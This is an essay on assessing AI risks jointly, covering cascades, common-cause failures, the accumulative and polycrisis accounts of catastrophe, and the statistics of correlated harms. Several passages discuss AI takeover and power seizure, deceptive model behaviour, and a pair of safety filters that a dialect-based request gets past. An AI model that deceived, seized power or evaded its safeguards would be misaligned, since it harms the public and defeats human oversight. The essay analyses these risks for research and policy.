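# Assessing interacting AI risks together instead of one dramatic scenario at a time

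## What it means to assess AI risks singly or together

AI risk assessment estimates what harm artificial intelligence might do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Governments, AI developers and academic researchers often assess one scenario at a time, such as an AI system escaping human control, someone engineering a pandemic with a model's help, or a major cyberattack. In this single-scenario assessment, they estimate each scenario's likelihood and damage while assuming that everything else stays normal. The case for assessing risks jointly is that everything else may not stay normal, because some risks are interacting risks, meaning that when one occurs, the likelihood or severity of another changes.

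People who assess AI risks singly generally know that the risks can interact. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI risks along seven dimensions such as intent and reach, treats each risk independently but warns that real ones are far more entangled. Its example is a race to build AI that raises international tension and ends with an authoritarian regime launching an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. The paper calls this a "polycrisis", a set of crises whose interaction makes the total harm much greater than the sum of the separate harms. The dispute is over whether such interactions are large enough to change an assessor's conclusions.

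### Likelihood, severity and the lines of a register

PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference guide, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. A river that floods is a hazard, and so is an AI model that gives usable instructions for making a pathogen. Likelihood is the probability that a hazard causes harm within a stated period. Severity is how much harm it causes if it does.

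In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) lists four meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequence. The last of these is the expected loss. Her example is a medical chatbot that gives wrong advice in 1% of consultations, where the average liability claim costs $500,000. If every piece of wrong advice leads to a claim, the expected loss is 0.01 × $500,000, or $5,000 per consultation. This is an average over many consultations, in which 99 of every 100 cost nothing and one costs $500,000. The EU AI Act similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*).

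A risk register is a list of scored hazards. The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July 2026 and explains the scoring in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Officials first write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score it from 1 to 5 for both impact and likelihood. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, and 5 means a chance above 25%. Likelihood is assessed over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over two years for malicious acts because malicious threats change faster. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood (5–25%) and 5 for impact.

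A small AI register on the same scales might have two lines. The first is an AI-assisted cyberattack that cuts a region's electricity, scored 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact. The second is the failure of an AI system that hospitals use to decide which patients to see first, scored 3 for both. Whoever scored the second line assumed that the hospital had power and a full staff. Both lines may be accurate on those terms, but the register has no column for the chance that both events happen in the same week, or for how much harm the hospital failure would do while the wards run on backup generators.

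The British register does better than this toy example. Of its 95 entries, 87 are standalone risks and 8 are linked scenarios, and officials do consider how a national power outage would bring down water, communications and transport in a "domino effect". In a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, Dan Jarvis, then the responsible minister, said that officials encourage policy makers to identify linked and compounding risks at every update (Jarvis 2026, *National Security*). However, the register's basic unit is still the individual entry.

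### How one risk can change another

In a common-cause failure, one event or shared component makes several things fail at once, without any of them causing the others. For example, a hospital, a bank and a water company might all use software built on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other firms adapt to their own tasks). If an unusual input triggers a flaw in that model, all three may fail on the same day. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes this situation as a monoculture, in which critical infrastructure relies widely on a single model. Within one model, a flaw can also affect several subjects. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) cites evidence that systems that produce insecure code also tend to give malicious advice and act deceptively in apparently unrelated settings.

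Risks with a common cause can be fairly easy to assess if the assessor knows about the shared component. Logan, Rachunok and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems*, give the example of a tsunami that damages several bridges along a highway. They class it as a direct risk, which the simplest methods can assess, because each loss traces straight back to the wave. AI risks can be harder to assess because the hospital and the bank may not know that they bought the same model.

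In a cascade, by contrast, one failure causes the next. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* gives the example of AI systems that control the water infrastructure used to cool the data centres on which AI systems run. If the water controller fails, through malfunction or attack, the data centres can overheat, disrupting every service that depends on them. The practical difference between a cascade and a common cause is where someone can intervene. An engineer can save the data centres by restoring the water quickly, but when a bank and a hospital use the same flawed model, repairing the bank's copy does not help the hospital. The two can also occur together, and *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, lists technical homogenization, the spread of similar systems, among the conditions that make cascades worse.

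Harms compound when they occur together and do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Suppose an AI-assisted attack cuts power to a city and, in the same two days, AI-generated messages in the name of the emergency services send residents to shelters that do not exist. Most people could check the messages against an official website if the power were on, and most would sit out the power cut where the authorities told them to if there were no false messages. The combination puts people on the road at night. This example is hypothetical, but the UK government lists both cyberattacks on power grids and disinformation among the means that hostile states may use.

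Harms can also use up response capacity, meaning the staff, money, attention and trust that a society can use to deal with them. British officials note in the same guide that AI can automate the launch of cyberattacks and lower the skill an attacker needs. If a wave of such attacks occupies a country's incident-response specialists for a month, and an AI system that manages hospital appointments breaks down in the third week for an unrelated reason, the hospital failure will last longer because the people who would have fixed it are busy. This happens even though the two events share no component and neither spreads to the other.

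One could class this as compounding, since the combined risk is again greater than the sum of the separate risks. A planner might be wary of doing so, though, because the remedy differs.

Spare responders help even against pairs of hazards that nobody considered together, while a defence against fake emergency messages addresses only that threat. The UK government already plans partly on this basis, preparing for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services.

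Interactions between risks can also reduce harm. An early AI accident may lead legislators to pass rules that prevent a worse one, and a long power cut would stop an AI-run attack that depended on a data centre without power. Officials do learn from failures. They added a line for "digital resilience failure" to the 2026 register after the global IT outage of July 2024, and they revised their work on power cuts after the 2025 outage in Spain and Portugal. It is harder to establish how much such learning lowers the later risk, and an accident may equally reduce the public trust that regulators need. But where one harm does reduce another, adding up separate estimates will overstate the total.

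Drawing an arrow between two events in a diagram is not evidence that one leads to the other. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an initial failure, its spread, the breakdown of a safeguard and the loss of any way to recover each need their own explanation, and that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path.

### Dramatic, sudden and isolated are different things

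Critics of single-scenario assessment often complain about "dramatic" scenarios, and in doing so they tend to confuse three contrasts. One is between dramatic and undramatic scenarios, which depends on how people react when they imagine them. An AI takeover is a more likely subject for a film than a cooling-water fault, but that doesn't help an assessor judge how probable either is, how fast it would happen or what would cause it.

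Whether a harm is sudden or gradual is a matter of time. The UK government separates acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which wear away at the economy, security or way of life over years. It counts the evolving impact of AI as chronic, next to climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses chronic risks by a separate method. (The cyberattacks that AI makes easier are acute, so AI turns up on both sides.)

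Whether a harm is isolated or interacting depends on its causes, not its speed. The Iberian power outage of 2025 was sudden, but it came from a cascading voltage surge. A recruitment model that wrongly rejects applicants from one district for ten years does gradual harm that need not interact with any other risk. Logan and colleagues note that disruption can start with an earthquake or a cyberattack, but also with a slow change in what a piece of infrastructure depends on.

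Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative AI risks, which differ in both speed and interaction. A decisive risk is existential catastrophe through one abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk is existential catastrophe through many smaller disruptions that weaken resilience until a trigger causes collapse. This distinction leaves out abrupt catastrophes with several interacting causes and gradual harms that do not interact with other harms. Showing that AI harm will probably be gradual is therefore not enough to show that AI risks need to be assessed together.

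### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

In finance and complexity science, systemic risk is the risk that a whole system fails through the links between its parts. If a bank collapses and its creditors then cannot pay their own debts, sound institutions fail along with unsound ones. Logan and colleagues apply the idea to engineered, social and political systems. When a storm disables a power grid, the outage disrupts water treatment, healthcare, transport and communications, and each disruption delays recovery from the others. They observe that many of these systems had passed individual risk assessments.

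The EU AI Act defines systemic risk differently, as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because they harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) adopt this definition in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* and acknowledge that it differs from the financial one. They reviewed 86 papers and identified 13 categories of systemic risk, including discrimination, environmental harm and loss of control, which have scale in common.

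A risk can be systemic in either sense without being systemic in the other. If one of the most advanced models helped a single group to build a weapon, the risk could be systemic under the Act even though no failure passed from one part of a system to another. If every bank in a country used the same modest, outdated credit model and it failed everywhere at once, a financial regulator would call the risk systemic, but it would not stem from the high-impact capabilities that the Act requires. The two senses overlap somewhat, since Recital 110 in the Act's preamble (reproduced by Uuk and colleagues) includes the risk of a chain reaction that affects an entire city. From here on, "systemic risk" means failure that spreads through the links of a system, unless the text specifies the EU's sense.

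### When adding up goes wrong

An assessor might estimate the expected loss from each AI risk on a list and add up the figures. The total is correct if each estimate accounts for cases where the other risks have occurred, and if the harm from two events together equals the sum of the harms each would cause alone.

Where both conditions hold, the sum is right even for risks with a common cause, because averages add whether or not the events are connected. But the sum doesn't show whether the losses will come close together. Ten losses spread over ten years and ten losses in one week can have the same expected total, and a government deciding how much money to keep in reserve needs to know which to expect.

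A cascade violates the first condition whenever the assessor has scored the later failure as if the earlier one could not happen, which makes the sum too low. The sum can also be too high. If the line for a power outage includes the water failures that follow, and the line for water failure includes them too, they are counted twice. Compounding and exhausted response capacity violate the second condition and make the true total larger than the sum, while harms that prevent other harms make it smaller. Ranking risks instead of adding them doesn't avoid the problem, because a risk that looks modest by itself but sets off several others will be ranked too low.

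The question, then, is when adding up separate assessments of AI risk gives the wrong answer, and by how much.

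## The argument that AI harms can combine into a catastrophe

An assessor could correctly judge that none of seven AI harms would end civilisation on its own, and still miss that together they might. This would be the most serious mistake that adding up separate assessments could produce. Two philosophers argue that it is a real possibility: Kasirzadeh through her account of accumulative risk, and Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, through the idea of a polycrisis.

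Both write about existential catastrophe, which Bales, following the philosopher Toby Ord, takes to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the plainest case. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also includes a nuclear war whose survivors never rise above subsistence and a totalitarian regime that permanently controls the whole world. By her benchmark, an existential catastrophe must be about as bad as premature human extinction.

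In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord reserves the word "catastrophe" for a "single decisive event rather than any combination of events that is bad in sum". Taken literally, this definition excludes any accumulation of smaller harms. I doubt this matters much, though, because Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario also ends in a collapse that a historian could date. She adds that anyone who wants to foresee the collapse has to study the years before it.

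### Earlier accounts of harm without a single culprit

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) distinguished misuse and accidents from structural harm, which results from the behaviour of many actors and has no single culprit. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) and Critch and Russell's (2023) taxonomy of societal-scale risks described how people could hand control to AI systems piece by piece.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) developed this idea under the name "gradual disempowerment". *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises it as a process in which AI replaces human workers and then human economic decision-makers, AI-generated content reshapes culture, and the state becomes an efficient bureaucracy that AI runs without democratic participation. In this process, institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and people can no longer reverse the change.

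Gradual disempowerment can happen while infrastructure keeps working and the economy grows, whereas the accumulative hypothesis ends in collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki add that handing decisions to AI is not yet disempowerment, because people may keep the right to overrule or replace a system, and that the loss becomes existential only when people have no realistic way to reverse it.

Other papers have since adopted the word "accumulative." *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones and lists mass unemployment and power concentration as accumulative. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the word for risk that builds up through a person's repeated conversations with AI, and its definition doesn't mention collapse.

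### Two routes to collapse

Kasirzadeh compares the decisive and accumulative routes by asking where the disturbance starts, how it spreads and what form the collapse takes.

On the decisive route, the disturbance starts with one superintelligent system. Her example is the paperclip maximiser, Nick Bostrom's hypothetical AI with the harmless-sounding goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computing power to help it make paperclips, and the extra computing power makes it better at acquiring whatever it needs next. Factories, power grids and markets all connect to it, so the disturbance quickly reaches every part of society. She assumes that dependence runs mostly in one direction, so nothing pushes back hard enough to slow the system down in the way that a shortage of prey limits a growing population of predators.

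On the accumulative route, many ordinary AI systems each do local damage. A trading system disturbs markets and a recommender system distorts public debate, but neither affects all of society. The damage spreads through particular links between parts of society and grows where one damaged part depends on another. Society recovers at times, but each round of damage leaves it less able to correct itself, until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed.

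This last point is the most valuable part of the argument because it changes what an assessor should look at. Greaves imagines someone helping a stranger across the road and unforeseeably causing a totalitarian takeover a century later. It seems odd to call the help a catastrophe, and she considers requiring that the causal chain would survive small changes in the starting conditions. A very fragile society passes that test in an unusual way, because a different trigger would lead to the same collapse. Suppose that any of 20 independent shocks could topple it, each with a 3% chance of happening in a given year. A register that scores the shocks one by one will list 20 unlikely events, but the chance that at least one of them happens that year is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

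### The 2040 thought experiment

Kasirzadeh illustrates how harms could accumulate into a catastrophe with a story set in 2040, when AI assistants, AI agents and internet-connected household devices run much of daily life. In the story, five kinds of harm have been building up, and she gives more support for some than for others.

| Harm | What she imagines by 2040 | What she offers in support |
|---|---|---|
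| Manipulation | Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible | Research on recommender systems, though none on this scale |
| Insecurity | Hijacked household devices attack power grids, and labs with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens | A 2022 study of whether drug-discovery AI could design compounds like the nerve agent VX |
| Surveillance and lost trust | Mass surveillance becomes normal in democracies, and people censor themselves | Spyware scandals in Greece and Poland, and a qualitative study in Uganda and Zimbabwe |
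| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of wealth | Economists' work on automation, but the figures belong to the story |
| Rights infringement | Privacy breaches and discriminatory profiling become routine | Mostly the surveillance described above |

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI had already destabilised, and the crash leads to protests and riots. Years of deepfakes have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order. Small errors in AI systems grow and spread to hospitals and communications networks. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate, regional conflicts turn into larger wars, and civilisation collapses beyond recovery.

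The surveillance part of this story has the best support, because much of it has already happened. The weapons part has less support than it seems to, since a study of toxic chemicals provides little evidence about pathogens. Her general claim that failures spread between connected systems is also well supported. She cites a mathematical study of cascades in interdependent networks by Buldyrev and colleagues (2010) and real blackouts.

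Kasirzadeh only imagines the steps from riots to wars to permanent collapse. She presents the whole scenario as a thought experiment, so this is no great criticism, but it limits what the scenario can show. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a case for extinction must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail when people live in such different places and circumstances. Kasirzadeh's argument requires only irreversible collapse, a weaker claim, but she still doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

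The trigger in her story also doesn't match her hypothesis that a "modest perturbation" could destroy a society that has lost its resilience. The trigger is a simultaneous attack on the electricity supply of three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. To show that the accumulated damage matters, she would need to compare the same attack on a healthy world and a weakened one, or tell the story with a much smaller shock.

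### A polycrisis in three claims

Bales starts from broad assumptions about the future rather than a detailed story, and they exclude what takeover scenarios usually rely on. He assumes that power stays divided among many people and institutions, so that no single actor can defy the rest of the world. Change is fast, but slow enough for people to engage with it. AI agents become common, but none of them pursues its goal without limit as the paperclip maximiser does. AI also grows much more capable and becomes central to the economy and the military. Bales doesn't defend these assumptions, and his conclusions apply only if something like them holds.

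He then makes three claims, which he writes in capitals. HARMS is the claim that AI will do several kinds of harm that are worth counting separately. This last condition matters because anyone can lengthen a list by splitting its entries, for example into Monday's disinformation and Tuesday's. He describes seven kinds:

- cyberattacks
- surveillance, including the inference of private facts from public data
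- disinformation
- weapons
- accidents
- lower wages and unemployment
- concentration of wealth and power

To give a sense of scale, he notes that the WannaCry attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. When he finished the paper in February 2025, he judged the cyber and biological capabilities of language models to be rudimentary and warned that events would overtake his survey.

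INTERACTION is the claim that these harms compound, and that the extra damage is large. For example, cyberattacks might leak the knowledge needed to build weapons, and people alienated by inequality might believe disinformation more readily. But seven harms make 21 pairs, and showing that one pair compounds doesn't show that the other 20 do, so Bales looks for a general mechanism. He argues that if some harms weaken society's capacity to respond, every other harm gets worse. He gives four ways this could happen.

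If AI raises unemployment and inequality, it may break the social contract. Bales draws here on Turchin (2023) and on Acemoglu and Johnson (2023), who argue that rising inequality makes more people compete for a place in the elite. Those who fail may try to overthrow the elite, with support from a population that feels left behind. The resulting conflict weakens the state.

AI harms may also exhaust the people and institutions that deal with them. His example is the COVID-19 pandemic in the UK, which at its peaks left the health system with little spare capacity. A long series of disasters can also cause "disaster fatigue", in which people become defeatist and institutions work less and less well.

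Another factor is elite inaction. Rich people can pay for a private hospital when an accident shuts the public one, and gated communities protect them from unrest, so they may notice AI's harms less and have less reason to use their power to counter those harms.

Finally, disinformation may degrade the information people rely on while AI is changing society so fast that it is already hard to keep up. People who distrust reliable sources, or who share no sources with their neighbours, will struggle to agree that a problem exists.

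Exhaustion seems to me the best supported of these mechanisms, because it doesn't depend on a theory of history and it happened recently. Elite inaction looks weakest as an explanation for the harms that matter most here, because money buys some protection from a hospital failure but much less from an engineered pandemic or a long national power cut.

The mechanisms can also reinforce one another. Bales imagines disinformation disrupting society, the disruption raising unemployment, and unemployment alienating people who then believe more disinformation. If each round adds a fixed fraction r of the harm the previous round added, an initial harm h grows to h/(1 − r) in total. The loop doubles the harm when r is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when r is 0.9. Nobody has measured r for any loop of this kind, so it is hard to say whether such a loop would do minor or catastrophic harm.

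CATASTROPHE is the claim that the combined harm causes or constitutes an existential catastrophe. Bales describes three endpoints. The first is extreme concentration of power, in which autocrats, monopolies or a few states use AI-run armies and surveillance to entrench themselves. The second is systemic control loss, in which competition pushes every powerful group to delegate more decisions until AI systems make most of the important ones. These systems may serve narrow interests, or pursue measurable targets such as GDP to the detriment of human wellbeing, and people may no longer be able to coordinate a change of course. The third is AI systems seizing power for themselves.

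At this stage he drops his opening assumptions, since power is not divided in a world under one dictator. This is legitimate because the assumptions describe only where the process starts. It is still hard to reconcile a state too weak to respond to harms with a dictatorship that controls everyone. He answers that capacity might fall in some states and rise in others, or that a weak state might suffer a coup and then become strong.

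CATASTROPHE is also weaker than it sounds. Bales concentrates on cases in which interactions make a catastrophe much worse or more likely, but he doesn't require that the catastrophe would have been avoided without them. His three claims could all be true even if one harm would have been enough to cause the catastrophe, and an assessor who studied only that harm would still have seen it coming. The case for joint assessment therefore depends on the stronger claim that the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without the interactions.

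### Why a takeover is easier in a weakened society

Sceptics about AI takeover often doubt that any system will be both capable enough to seize power and intent enough on it to risk trying. Bales accepts that these doubts have some force today, but he argues that they have less in a polycrisis because AI systems working for very powerful people or states would already hold a great deal of power. They would need less capability to take the rest. Trying would also be less risky, so even a system with a weaker drive for power might do it. Concentrated power is also easier to capture because a single strike can take most of it.

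A polycrisis would also take away much of society's capacity to respond, making it less likely to recognise the danger, agree that it must act, or coordinate once it does. Bales considers the possibility that a polycrisis would make people warier of AI and so better prepared, but doubts that this would outweigh the damage.

Takeover and polycrisis are therefore compatible predictions. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover has a 1% chance in a healthy society and a 5% chance in a polycrisis, and that a polycrisis has a 20% chance. The overall chance of takeover is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.8%. An assessor who assumes society stays healthy will report 1%. So even someone who cares only about takeover has a reason to study unemployment and disinformation.

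### Objections and replies

Kasirzadeh raises the objection that humanity has survived every past collapse of a civilisation. She replies that modern societies are so tightly connected that a regional failure can become a global one, as the COVID-19 pandemic did. I think this only partly answers the objection. The pandemic shows how far a disruption can spread, but it didn't permanently disable the societies it reached, and people can use the same connections to send vaccines and money.

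*Sequence summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and refers to a model on which even the 2008 financial crisis carried some risk of premature extinction. But that risk might be tiny, and a model on which every setback carries some risk gives no special reason to worry about setbacks caused by AI. This objection applies less to Bales, because his endpoints don't depend on physical ruin. He has to show instead that a bad regime would last, and Greaves points out that even someone living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain of that.

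Another objection is that cumulative effects are too complex to predict, which would make the accumulative model useless to an assessor. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects the real world. She proposes monitoring for early warning signs and simulating how harms interact. But realism alone doesn't make a model useful. She leaves open how to set the thresholds for raising an alarm, and she concedes that researchers don't yet know how different feedback loops combine.

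Vredenburgh suggests a better answer in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, using a financial crisis as her model. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures passed without prompting stricter rules. Accidents therefore gave little warning until the system was close to its tipping point. After the crisis, central banks came to rely on stress tests, which check whether a bank could survive a given shock without anyone having to predict which shock will come. Vredenburgh acknowledges that comparable tests of how well a society would withstand AI harms still need to be developed.

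Her discussion also shows why accumulated risk is hard to stop even when people know about it. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Each new AI system adds only a little risk and may bring large benefits, so the principle permits it. The same principle may require caution when applied to all the systems together, and it doesn't specify whether regulators should assess them individually or together. She notes that decisive risk can build up this way too, as developers release a series of slightly more advanced systems.

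Jedlička objects that the gradual scenarios leave out society's reaction. He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes things worse, and assume that people stand by while AI spreads at about the same pace everywhere. But people have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. The EU, China and the United States also regulate AI quite differently.

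This is a good criticism of how smooth the scenarios are, but it is somewhat unfair to Kasirzadeh. She describes citizens resisting surveillance, though in her account their resistance provokes more of it, and she allows for partial recoveries. The charge of a passive public hardly applies to Bales, who makes unrest one of his central mechanisms. Resistance also doesn't always make the world safer. Jedlička himself expects that it could lead to violent conflict or revolution, which a society already under strain might handle badly.

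A causal story also becomes less likely with each added step. If a story has seven steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a 21% chance. At 50% per step, it has less than a 1% chance. This counts heavily against the 2040 scenario as a forecast, though Kasirzadeh never claimed it was one. It is a much weaker objection to Bales, because HARMS requires only that enough of his harms occur. If seven independent harms each had a 50% chance, there would be less than a 1% chance of all seven occurring, but a 77% chance of at least three.

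Bales's argument needs all three claims to be true, however, and the chance of that could be low. If HARMS had an 80% chance of being true, INTERACTION a 50% chance given HARMS, and CATASTROPHE a 5% chance given both, the chance of all three would be 2%. Bales offers no such figures and doesn't argue that a polycrisis is likely. He compares his work to how NASA studies possible mission failures to identify those plausible enough to prepare for. A 2% chance would be more than enough by that standard. The same objection applies to the decisive route, since the traditional takeover argument needs AI that is both extremely power-seeking and extremely capable.

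The most important limitation of the polycrisis model is that Bales deliberately leaves out AI's benefits and the interactions that reduce harm. He mentions that AI might strengthen cyber defence more than attack, detect disinformation, or make governments more capable, but he sets these benefits aside. He also sets aside interactions such as an accident that prompts regulation. He wants to understand the futures in which things go badly wrong, and he expects harmful effects to dominate in those. This is reasonable if the aim is to show that a polycrisis is possible. However, his argument does not establish how likely a polycrisis is, or even that interactions between AI's effects make the world more dangerous on average. He says that a full evaluation would have to ask whether AI's benefits prevent the harms, and that he lacks the space to do it.

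### The case for concentrating on one severe scenario

Someone could accept nearly all of this and still think that AI risk assessors should spend their time on a few severe scenarios. The best reason is that, as Greaves notes, reducing the probability of an existential catastrophe even slightly could plausibly have enormous expected value. A reduction of one in a million is worth 8,000 lives in expectation if we count only the roughly eight billion people alive today, and far more if we include future generations. Few improvements to a recruitment model or a recommender system could do as much good.

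The argument is stronger because some harms are irreversible. A government that underestimates unemployment can raise benefits the following year, but nobody can correct a mistake that ends in extinction. It makes sense to do the most careful advance work on harms that leave no chance to learn afterwards.

Severe scenarios are also easier to measure and to make someone responsible for. Before releasing a model, an AI developer can take responsibility for testing whether it helps people make pathogens, and can decide in advance which result would stop the release. It is much harder to say who should be responsible for addressing the erosion of public trust, or how much erosion is too much. Kasirzadeh's proposals reflect this difference. She recommends centralised control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation for decisive risks. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that share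 data and watch for thresholds, but nobody has yet defined those thresholds. Each member of such a network can easily come to assume that another is watching.

There are never enough people to study every combination of risks. Ten risks make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and most of those combinations will turn out not to matter. A small team that tries to study them all will study each one badly. It could instead understand one route to catastrophe well enough to block it, which would help regardless of what else was going wrong at the time.

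I find this convincing as an argument about what people should work on. Irreversibility, ownership and limited staff are good reasons to organise the work around a few severe scenarios. Severity alone doesn't favour the decisive route, because an accumulative catastrophe would be just as bad, and a risk isn't large just because it's easy to measure. But even the good reasons don't justify assuming that everything else stays normal when estimating how likely the severe scenarios are. If Bales is right about takeover, that assumption makes the estimate too low for the scenario the specialists care about most. The specialists could correct this without studying all 45 pairs, by asking how their scenario would unfold if the people they rely on to stop it were already busy with something else.

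## How dependence between risks changes the probabilities

Asking how a scenario would unfold if the responders were already busy means asking for a conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has happened. Two events are dependent if the chance of one changes when the other happens. If they are independent, the chance of both is the product of their separate chances. *Risk Assessment*, an engineering textbook, calls dependence positive when the failure of one component makes another more likely to fail. Dependence is negative when one failure makes the other less likely.

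Dependence between risks can change the average loss over many years. Often, though, it changes only the chance of a very bad year, so an assessor can get every average right and still be badly surprised.

### Safeguards that share a weakness

Suppose an AI developer has two filters to stop a model from helping people make a pathogen. One checks the request and the other checks the answer, and each misses 10% of dangerous exchanges (an invented figure). If the misses are independent, 1% of dangerous exchanges (0.1 × 0.1) get past both filters.

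But if the developer built both filters on the same language model, a request in an obscure dialect may get past both for the same reason. Reliability engineers often describe this with the beta-factor model, which the international safety standard IEC 61508 suggests for calculating how often a safety system fails when someone needs it. The model splits each safeguard's failure probability Q into a shared part, βQ, and a part of its own, (1 − β)Q. Both safeguards fail if the shared cause occurs or if each fails for its own reasons:

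P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

If a fifth of failures have a shared cause, β is 0.2 and the result is 0.02 + 0.08², or about 2.6%. Assuming independence would give 1%.

The error grows as the developer adds safeguards. A third filter of the same kind lowers the chance that all three fail to 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2.1%. The assessor, who assumes independence, would estimate 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of about 20. Even a hundred more filters would not bring the figure below 2%, because the shared cause makes them all fail. The developer would do better to keep two filters and build them on different models. If that halved the shared fraction of failures to a tenth, the chance that both fail would fall to 1.8%.

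A fifth is a large fraction by the standards of nuclear engineering. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that in about 1.07% of failure events involving motor-driven pumps at American nuclear plants, two pumps fail together. For a pair of pumps, this corresponds to a β of about 2%. Even a fraction this small matters when the equipment is reliable. If each pump failed once in 1,000 attempts to start it (an invented rate) and the failures were independent, both would fail together about once in a million attempts. With a β of 2%, they would fail together about 21 times in a million.

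The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause defeats every safeguard at once, but a real flaw might defeat only two filters out of three. The alpha-factor model that Ma and colleagues use counts these cases separately. Its parameter α₂ is the share of failure events in which exactly two components fail, α₃ is the share in which exactly three fail, and so on. Estimating these shares requires more data, because there must be enough recorded double and triple failures to count.

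### The same average with a much worse extreme

Shared causes can also be broader than a flaw in a model. A war, a recession or an exhausted civil service might make every harm on a register more likely for a year or so. Suppose ten harms each have a 5% chance of happening in any given year. If they are independent, five or more will happen in the same year about once every 15,700 years.

Suppose instead that one year in ten is stressed. In a stressed year each harm has a 32% chance of occurring, and in any other year a 2% chance. The average chance of each harm is still 5% (0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2%).

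| | Ten independent harms | One year in ten is stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each harm per year | 5% | 5% |
| Expected number of harms per year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Years with no harm at all | 60% | 74% |
| Years with five or more harms | 1 in 15,700 | 1 in 54 |

Every entry in the register is correct in both cases, and so is the total if the costs add. But a government with enough specialists to handle four harms a year would be overwhelmed about twice a century in the stressed case and almost never in the independent one. The difference arises because the harms all become more likely at the same time in the stressed case, even though none of them causes another.

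Clustering makes quiet years more common, because harms that would otherwise be spread across several years happen together. The chance of five years without any harm is 8% if the harms are independent and 22% if they cluster, as the third row of the table shows. A government that relaxes after five quiet years would therefore be reassured by a record that is more likely in the dangerous case, where harms cluster.

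### Why correlation can miss the worst cases

Correlation usually means a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. In the stressed-year example, the correlation between any two of the ten harms is only 0.17, which many analysts would call weak. Yet a bad year is about 290 times as frequent as it would be if the harms were independent.

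Small correlations grow when many risks are added together. Cooke, Kousky and Joe call them micro correlations and warn that they undermine risk management that relies on diversification, the practice of spreading exposure over many separate risks. As a hypothetical example, suppose two insurers each cover 1,000 different firms against failures of their AI systems. If the losses of any two firms have a correlation of 0.01 and all the firms' losses have the same variance, the correlation between the two insurers' total losses is about 0.91. Losses specific to individual firms largely average out, so most of the variation in each total comes from whatever affects all the firms. An analyst who compared the firms two at a time would probably dismiss a correlation of 0.01 as noise.

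Correlation combines ordinary and disastrous months in a single figure, so it can be close to zero even when two harms reach their extremes together. Suppose an analyst scores two kinds of AI-related harm every month from 0 to 100, and each score is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. In 99% of months, neither score exceeds 99 and the two are unrelated. In the remaining 1%, both are above 99 and rise and fall together. With these invented numbers, the correlation is 0.03, and the analyst would need more than 4,000 months of records to distinguish it reliably from zero. Yet both scores exceed 99 in 1% of months, compared with 0.01% if they were independent.

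Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, trace such mistakes to intuitions about correlation that risk managers apply too widely. Correlation is a natural measure of dependence when losses follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) or one of its close relatives, but risk managers carry the same intuitions over to losses that don't.

Copulas were devised to describe dependence more fully. A copula is a mathematical function that describes how risks occur together, leaving aside how large each of them is. To build one, a statistician first replaces every loss with its percentile, so that the worst 1% of losses all lie above 0.99. The copula C(u, v) then gives the probability that the first loss is at or below percentile u while the second is at or below percentile v. The chance that both are in their worst 1% is

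1 − 0.99 − 0.99 + C(0.99, 0.99)

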